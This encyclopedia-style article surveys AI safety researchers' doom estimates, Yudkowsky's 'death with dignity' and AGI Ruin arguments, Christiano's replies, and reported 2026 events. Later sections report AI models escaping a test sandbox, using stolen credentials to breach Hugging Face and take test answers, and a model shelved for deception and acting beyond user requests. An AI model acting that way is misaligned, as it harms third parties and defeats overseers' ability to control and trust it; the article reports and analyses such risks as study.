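# Resignation and "death with dignity" among AI safety researchers

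## What doom estimates are and who holds the highest ones

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some people in the field think that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and a few think this is nearly certain. In an April 2022 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, proposed that people who expect this should aim for humanity to "die with dignity". The post set off a long argument about how to live and work with that expectation and how it affects people's morale, careers and judgement.

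Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. A person's timelines are their forecast of when AI will match or exceed humans at nearly all tasks, a level that many in the field call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on internet forums, and newspapers adopted it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

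Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent most of its first two decades on the mathematical theory of alignment. Nate Soares became its executive director in 2015 and later its president, and he and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the debate about their pessimism took place in posts and comments on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, with few journal articles. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about clear reasoning, and much of the early writing on alignment appeared there. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many people in the movement came to rank AI among the world's gravest risks.

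### Why two estimates may describe different things

People quote doom estimates as bare percentages, which hides differences in what they mean by "doom". Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. In the spring of 2023, one published list gave the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, and newspapers soon afterwards gave it as 50%. Christiano had given separate estimates for several overlapping outcomes. He put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, about 20% on extinction, and about 20% on an AI takeover.

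Estimates also differ in the period they cover. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the remark but restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period by about six years. Other people give a figure for this century or don't specify a period. Someone who expects advanced AI to be a long way off may think it would almost always be fatal and still report a low number for the next ten years.

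Some estimates also assume that the dangerous technology gets built. The relation is a simple product:

P(doom from AGI by a date) = P(AGI by that date) × P(doom by that date, given AGI)

Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 40% chance that, if it does, catastrophe follows by then. The researcher can truthfully report either 20%, the overall chance of catastrophe through AGI by 2040, or 40%, the chance if AGI arrives. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a doom estimate of 50%, but only if someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

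Finally, people differ in how much they defer to one another. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after considering other people's views. He gave 10–20% again in August 2026 and, as Scribner reports, added that anyone offering such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Shendruk objects for this reason that the numbers seem as authoritative as measurements without having data behind them. That is a fair objection to using them as forecasts. They are still useful as a rough record of belief, because a researcher who says 99% will probably plan their life differently from one who says 5%.

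### How unusual near-certainty is

Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, according to Scribner. Scribner's other examples are much lower: 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and around 20% for Elon Musk. Scribner gives no figure for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, only his view that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a public list of estimates from 39 well-known people, only Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark gave a number or range entirely at 90% or above. However, well-known people who volunteer estimates are a poor sample.

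*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey with detailed results, conducted in 2023. The survey team contacted researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The team randomly assigned each respondent at most one of three wordings of the extinction question, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

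| Cause and period named in the question | Replies | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a small minority gave very high answers. On a related question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

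The table also shows how unreliable such estimates are. Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can change answers a great deal, and cite an earlier experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was phrased.

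Critics thought the survey was slanted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, because many took what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high, and near-certainty of doom is rarer among AI researchers than they suggest.

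The survey is now out of date. Its respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and AI agents did so in under three. Opinion on the pace of AI development has probably changed too. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey of AI researchers in November 2026, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys differ in their samples and questions, and a researcher can favour slowing down while having quite a low doom estimate.

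### Estimates among safety researchers

People who work on AI risk give higher numbers than AI researchers in general, as one would expect of people who chose the work because the danger worried them, but few give numbers close to Yudkowsky's. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, including some who had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 replies (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent gave 98% and 96%,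 while another gave about 2% for both.

These questions cover more than extinction. One respondent noted that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible, so the answers probably overstate how many people expected everyone to die. An August 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, with 75 replies from 135 invitations, included a more direct question about an existential catastrophe from AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%.

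Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer a question close to his first one with a probability of more than 10%, but only 11 of 19 (58%) did. In April 2022 he told readers of Yudkowsky's post that most people working full-time on alignment had far lower doom estimates than Yudkowsky did.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a later survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio, which found a similar misreading about timelines. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they believed that their colleagues did. However, respondents generally did think that the field was not on track to solve alignment. AE Studio recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, so the sample leans towards readers of the forum where Yudkowsky's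 views had most influence.

The best figures for 2026 come from a February survey of people attending a summit for leaders in existential-risk work. The 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with nine respondents at 70% or more. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher doom estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so the expected date explains little of the disagreement. Critics objected that the guest list favoured one intellectual circle, and one of them counted MIRI and the campaigners for a pause as separate from it. The survey may therefore miss some of the highest estimates.

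Public warnings grew sharper later that year. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such alarm has become common among prominent researchers, but it is still far from an estimate of 95%.

### What the disagreement is about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' doom estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 replies, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could switch them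 off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation. Safety researchers' average agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics.

The clusters are tendencies, and many people hold views from more than one. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research, which he takes as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But their lack of worry could equally explain their lack of knowledge, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. His sample also included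 only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

Differences in values seem to matter less. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of Lex Fridman's podcast guests into premises. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Yudkowsky's near-certainty likewise rests on claims about how AI works and how people will handle it, above all the claim that alignment is too hard to get right in time.

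### Pessimism, resignation and disengagement

All of these surveys measure belief, but discussions of "doomers" often conflate what people believe with how they feel and what they do. Pessimism here means holding a high doom estimate, regardless of how one feels or acts. Resignation means accepting failure as settled and reducing one's effort because of it. Disengagement means leaving the work or doing much less of it.

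Any of these can occur without the others. Respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey thought their field was not on track to succeed, but they were still working in it. A researcher resigned to failure may stay in the job for years while trying less. People also leave AI safety because they are tired, want better pay or have come to think the risk is small, and none of these reasons is evidence of despair. Surveys of current researchers are also unlikely to reach anyone who has already left the field out of hopelessness.

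The title of Yudkowsky's post made the confusion worse. "Death with dignity" usually refers to assisted dying, as in Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which voters approved in 1994 and which allows terminally ill adults to obtain a prescription for lethal medication. Readers who knew the phrase in that sense could easily conclude that Yudkowsky wanted humanity to accept its death and stop trying to prevent it. He rejected that reading in the post, where he used "dignity" to mean improving humanity's odds of survival, even slightly. A commenter called AI_WAIFU replied that, on an emotional level, adopting such a goal still amounted to giving up.

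## Why some researchers expected near-certain failure, and how their reasons have held up

In 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations in which Yudkowsky and other researchers argued about how hard alignment would be. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) names Soares, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky among the participants. According to one reader's later summary, Ngo thought people could avert disaster by getting better at overseeing AI systems while those systems were still fairly weak. Yudkowsky thought this would not be enough, because he expected alignment to be much harder and AI to improve much faster.

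In June 2022, Yudkowsky collected his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), as 43 numbered points that he introduced as a poorly organised list of rants. The claim is narrower than the tone suggests. He thinks scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also sets a low bar for success, since he would accept an AGI that did something decisive for humanity's safety with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks even that is out of reach on the first attempt, with present methods and in the time available.

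### One attempt on an untested system

Engineers normally learn from failure. Yudkowsky's central point is that they can't once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake. Researchers would have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", using only what they had learned from weaker systems.

He gives several reasons why weaker systems will mislead developers. Developers train a model by running it, scoring its output and adjusting it towards higher scores. They can do this safely only where a bad output does no lasting harm, so the good behaviour has to carry over to situations where bad behaviour would be fatal. A much more capable system also has options that its predecessors lacked. A weak AI has no real chance of overpowering its makers, and training it to behave well in a simplified version of that situation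 may not affect what a stronger AI does when the chance is real.

Deception makes this worse. Yudkowsky guesses that AI systems will start feigning good behaviour when about half of the alignment problems have appeared. Researchers would then first meet the other half in systems that might already be hiding things from them.

He also argues that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to earn good scores. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it made humans intelligent enough to eventually reach the Moon. But people never adopted the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception.

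Paul Christiano wrote the most detailed reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees that AI systems could seize power abruptly, that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and that there is only one critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky moves from this last point to a much stronger claim, that researchers can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano argues that they can build small models of alignment failures, including deception, and study them. He thinks the real difficulty lies with institutions, because nothing will force a company to solve alignment before it builds AGI.

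Christiano also doubts that any single leap in capability has to be very large, because developers keep training their systems as capability rises. They also reward impressive results at every stage, which works against any system that conceals its abilities. He prefers to compare AI training to animal breeding rather than natural selection, because people deliberately shape it. He expects that humans carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though this might fail far beyond it.

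Much therefore depends on how much each generation of AI differs from the one before. If the steps are small, researchers can learn something about the next model from failures in the current one. But they may not have long to do so, because Christiano thinks the change from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world will probably take years, and could take months.

### Competition and the missing plan

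Yudkowsky thinks no company can resolve the first argument by declining to build such a system, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He estimated that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. In his view, restraint by the biggest developers would delay the deadline, but only a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would remove it.

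He concludes that whoever first has AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", one large action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that kills everyone. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not advocate this and uses it only to show how much power the task needs. He thinks any AI strong enough for such an act would also be dangerous, and that no weaker, safer AI could do it.

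Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as doing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that other systems are dangerous, and taking up resources that a hostile AI would have used to grow. He also thinks the idea is politically toxic. A company able to restrict the world's chips could also dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political agreement to restrict AI would be an unusual success, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

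Yudkowsky took the state of the field as further evidence. He wrote that a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier, and would have many more of its best scientists working on the problem. He thought most safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties and that no existing plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. But he doubts that successful projects usually start with the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants. He also sees MIRI's failure to design an agent that would let people shut it down as weak evidence, because society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI could not have solved most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

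The last part of the case is that the people in charge would carry on even after seeing signs of danger. In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined a researcher at DeepMind using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to find signs that a system was planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what they could do about it, and nobody would know. They would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and rival projects were close behind. *AGI Ruin* makes the related point that people could learn that a moderately capable system wants to kill them and still not know how to build a more capable one that doesn't.

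### How the steps add up to near-certainty

Each step closes an exit that another leaves open. If a cautious company stops, a careless one continues. If it builds only weak AI, it can't stop the careless one, and if it builds strong AI it has to get alignment right first time. On this account humanity survives only if several things all go well. Yudkowsky does not derive his estimate from a calculation, but a simple one illustrates the structure. Suppose survival needs five things, each with an even chance given that the earlier ones have happened:

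P(survival) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Nobody in this example is very confident that any particular step will fail, yet the chance of doom comes to 97%.

Yudkowsky then lowers the odds further to correct for optimism. People entering a hard field usually start out hopeful and become more pessimistic as their ideas fail. If the first serious failure in AI kills everyone, researchers can't learn pessimism this way, so he thinks they should adopt a veteran's pessimism in advance. According to a cruder version of this rule in the April post, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in such an unfamiliar domain really has none.

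Christiano answers that hopes "can be disjunctive", meaning that one success may be enough. Suppose there are five independent routes to survival and each has only a 20% chance:

P(at least one works) = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This argument depends mostly on the five routes being independent. If a single sudden jump in AI ability would defeat all of them, five routes are little better than one. Yudkowsky thinks the usual proposals would fail together in this way, because they all rely on behaviour in weak systems carrying over to strong ones. Christiano expects a more gradual process, in which AI helps with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

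Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity could avoid an AI takeover through luck. He put the chance of avoiding one above 10% even if the AI safety field did not grow and had no surprising insights. In his scenario, AI of roughly human ability turns out to be fairly easy to align. Training on huge amounts of text gives a model a good grasp of ordinary human concepts, including what a supervisor hopes it will do, and a little further training is enough to make it act accordingly. Companies add simple safeguards, such as AI systems that look for dangers in other AI systems. Aligned systems then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people use them to do alignment research, secure computers or persuade governments that the danger is real.

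He considers three objections: that AI may become too powerful too quickly, that human-level ability may come with dangerous ambitions, and that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely. This still leaves room for a great deal of pessimism, because if each objection had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22%. One of the conditions he considered favourable has also weakened. He noted in 2023 that the best models had received very little reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results and can reward deception. He guessed that this would get worse, and companies have since used far more of it.

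Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger against a 99% doom estimate than against an 80% one, but it still matters for how people should act. Yudkowsky placed humanity at the flat bottom of a logistic success curve, an S-shaped graph of survival chance against effort, where more work barely changes the odds. Karnofsky thinks the situation "could really go lots of different ways", so he expects every improvement in research, security or regulation to help. He compares society's likely handling of AI to a bednet full of holes, which may still keep someone from catching malaria.

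Christiano's main objection is also to Yudkowsky's confidence. He thinks *AGI Ruin* raises many good considerations but draws conclusions much stronger than its arguments support. He wrote that if Yudkowsky's intuitions came from twenty years of evidence, they should let him predict events better than people without those intuitions. Christiano offered to make competing predictions.

### Whether anyone listened

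The April 2022 post contains some forecasts that people can now check. Yudkowsky wrote that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end", referring to those who understood the danger. He added that he might be wrong, but that even if people did listen it would not help much, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

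The forecast that nobody would listen seems to have held up poorly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI development. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although Yudkowsky had singled out Meta, then called Facebook, as the company that would carry on regardless. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately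 pace" development* quotes the signatories' warning that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

The signatories asked for American support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI down. Despite the warning, they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

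Calls for a slowdown grew stronger in September, when Amodei asked for one and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to set up a joint framework for pacing development. In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit.

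Yudkowsky's claim about competition has held up much better. The July signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which is close to what he wrote in 2022, and Axios reported fears that a slowdown in America alone would hand the lead to China. But Christiano had also called restraint a difficult policy problem on which countries might well fail to cooperate, so this does little to favor Yudkowsky's view over his. They disagree about whether cooperation is hard or practically hopeless. The heads of rival companies have begun asking for it, which is some evidence that it isn't hopeless, though an actual agreement to slow down would be much better evidence.

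### Whether managers stopped

Events have also tested the prediction that managers would go ahead despite warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the security test they were being given. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI told Nolan that it had deactivated the more capable model, a research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

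A second case followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level of danger in its safety policy. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic was meanwhile insisting its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful use.

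The closest match to Yudkowsky's scenario is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

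Yudkowsky had imagined managers learning that a system might be deceiving people and deciding to carry on. OpenAI's managers withheld the product, though the market was fiercely competitive and the release date was close. If Yudkowsky predicted that companies would never act on such warnings, he was wrong. The episode also supports Christiano's view that deception would show up early enough for researchers to study it.

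However, OpenAI withheld one version and kept developing the series. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it published the safety documentation for the successor, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The quick replacement fits both views. Christiano would expect developers to find a fault, correct it and learn something. Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In the April post he expected the troublesome signal to vanish. Lower measured deception in a later model would fit either account, so researchers need evidence about why the measurements fell.

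### What keeps present systems safe, and for how long

The evaluation group METR provided some evidence of that kind in October 2026, in its review of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

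This supports the pessimists more clearly than anything else that year. Safety that comes from a system's weakness disappears as the system improves, so Yudkowsky thought experience with weak AI would be a poor guide to stronger AI. But the review does not confirm his prediction that alignment will fail when that safety disappears. Anthropic also let an outside group see material it withheld from the public, which is more openness than his 2022 posts would suggest.

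In a November update, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its timelines. All the forecasters who contributed to it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

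Timelines are not direct evidence of whether alignment will work, and the February 2026 summit survey found only a weak link between early dates and high doom estimates. Shorter timelines do undermine any hope that depends on years of trial and error. But the group's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Christiano predicted this in 2022, when he wrote that AI would accelerate research well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He considered it a reason for hope because the same systems could accelerate alignment research, but they will also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. By 2026 he was warning that people might soon lose control of AI.

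### "Have we already lost?"

In April 2026, before most of these events, a researcher who had worked on the original proposal for responsible scaling policies assessed the field in a series of posts. Under such policies, companies promise to hold back AI systems that reach dangerous levels of ability until adequate protections are in place. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), the researcher considered whether the AI safety community had passed a point after which doom is both likely and effectively outside its control. The researcher had become more pessimistic since 2024 but still concluded that it had not passed that point.

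Their first reason for pessimism was that voluntary promises seemed unlikely to hold. Most companies had weaker policies than Anthropic's, many of those policies never mentioned withdrawing a model from use, and Anthropic had since loosened its own. AI was also progressing quickly. METR had found in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing exponentially, and the trend had held or accelerated over the following year. The researcher could no longer rule out that programming would be almost completely automated by 2028.

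Ambitious alignment research had mostly not paid off, including attempts to fully understand models' internal workings and the mathematical programme of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2022 complaint, but slow progress on a few approaches is not enough to show that the problem is out of reach.

The researcher estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so any mistake or self-serving belief there could affect the whole field. One reader called this an exaggeration, because there are many other safety organisations. Another replied that technical researchers without access to the largest models are at a serious disadvantage, because smaller models don't show most of the worrying behaviour. The last reason was American politics. The Trump administration had opposed or revoked several measures the researcher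 favoured, and had made international agreement less likely by antagonising allies.

The third part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) gives the reasons for hope. Most people who build or regulate AI do not want to die, and the American public distrusts the technology, though more over jobs and electricity than extinction. Government safety institutes and company safety teams had mostly survived. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power. That helps if one trusts Anthropic, but if not, the concentration of talent there matters more. The researcher also thought that people reason better about concrete dangers than abstract ones, and that some of the dangers from AI were starting to become concrete.

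The reason most relevant to the 2022 dispute was that improvised alignment methods had worked for longer than some people expected. Models were still poor at covert action, their written reasoning was still fairly honest, and nobody had seen them pursue consistent goals of their own or deliberately sabotage a company's work. The Hugging Face break-in three months later weakened this argument, although those models were trying to raise a test score and showed no sign of aiming to take over.

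One reader had doubted from the start that good behaviour was a reason for optimism. The reader argued that if Claude began to scheme while still fairly weak, Anthropic could publish the evidence and make a better case for slowing down than anything it had done so far. OpenAI's disclosure in July had something like this effect, and the employees' letter appeared a week later.

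## The "death with dignity" argument

Yudkowsky published his post on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, two months before he set out his full reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*. In the post, he assumed that humanity was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and discussed what people who agreed with him should aim for and how they should behave.

### A goal that people can still advance

The argument starts from a problem of motivation. Yudkowsky thought humanity's survival had become so unlikely that even a project that doubled the chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%" when rounded. He expected people to find it hard to keep working for such a small improvement.

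According to a reader's summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, people who care about human survival but see no promising way to secure it will often do nothing, even though some actions still have a better chance than others. They may stay in bed, depressed, or spend a salary from a technology company on short-term pleasures. To avoid this, they could change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them, but people have rarely managed that. They could instead convince themselves that something they can do will probably work, or adopt a different goal towards which they can still make progress.

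Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal to dignity. The summary explains why he thought this would do less damage than false hope. A person's beliefs depend on one another, so someone who insists that a plan will work has to distort their other beliefs about AI to fit, and then makes worse predictions and decisions. A new goal can also lead people astray if the best action for it differs from the best action for the old one. Yudkowsky limited this risk by defining dignity in terms of the old goal, so people pursuing it should mostly do what they would have done for the old goal if tiny chances of success motivated them.

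For example, he imagined a DeepMind researcher finding signs of deception, and thought humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had at least warned the managers. The warning might not save anyone, but a world where someone can give it is slightly closer to surviving than one where nobody can.

### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a survival chance of *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). A base-2 logarithm turns every doubling of those odds into a step of the same size:

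log odds in bits = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each step is one bit, a unit from information theory, and earns one dignity point. Even odds score zero, and lower odds score below zero.

| Survival chance | Log odds (bits) | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
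| 90% | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one bit, as is raising it from 50% to 66.7%. But the second increase adds 16.7 percentage points, about 167 times as much as the first. Going from 0.1% to 50% takes about ten bits, so ten projects worth one bit each would be enough if their benefits didn't overlap.

Yudkowsky could describe a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival as worth one bit because, when that chance is near zero, doubling it is almost the same as doubling the odds. This isn't true at higher probabilities. For example, doubling a 50% chance would make survival certain, which no finite number of bits can do.

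*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) had already discussed log odds in this context, alongside a model in which several independent dangers must each get through layers of defence to cause extinction.

Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims and disliked most of his wording, but he liked measuring progress in log odds of survival. He imagined a research breakthrough that both men considered a great success. It might lower his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Survival would become ten percentage points more likely by Christiano's estimate and one point more likely by Yudkowsky's, so they would seem to disagree about the breakthrough. In log odds the gains are close, at about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky, so they would agree on how much the work helped and disagree only about how bad things had been beforehand.

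Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit rules out nine of ten possibilities, which provides about 3.3 bits of information. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials and someone who thinks it has ten can agree on that figure, but the first expects to need another 6.6 bits and the second nearly 30.

Progress is easier to measure on the lock than in alignment, because everyone knows that a dial has ten digits. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how many bits a piece of alignment research is worth. One LessWrong reader remarked that they had never seen an argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for the mathematics to be useful. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether much of the field's current research helps at all, and expressing progress in bits can't settle that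 disagreement.

### How hard to work on a flat curve

Log odds have another attraction for Yudkowsky, because on that scale his logistic success curve becomes a straight line. If *x* stands for everything that contributes to success, the curve is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The curve's slope is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of survival, and it measures how much a little more effort raises that chance. The slope is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 1%, so the same effort raises the chance about 25 times less at 1% than at 50%. At 0.1%, it raises the chance about 250 times less.

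Yudkowsky did not show that humanity's chances follow this curve, but a commenter gave one reason why they might. Suppose alignment succeeds only if research reaches some threshold of quality, and uncertainty about the quality it will reach follows a logistic distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Each unit of improvement then adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold lies. With a normal distribution, which gives extreme outcomes less weight, each unit would add more bits when success was further away. In both cases, effort adds very little to the actual chance of survival when that chance is close to zero.

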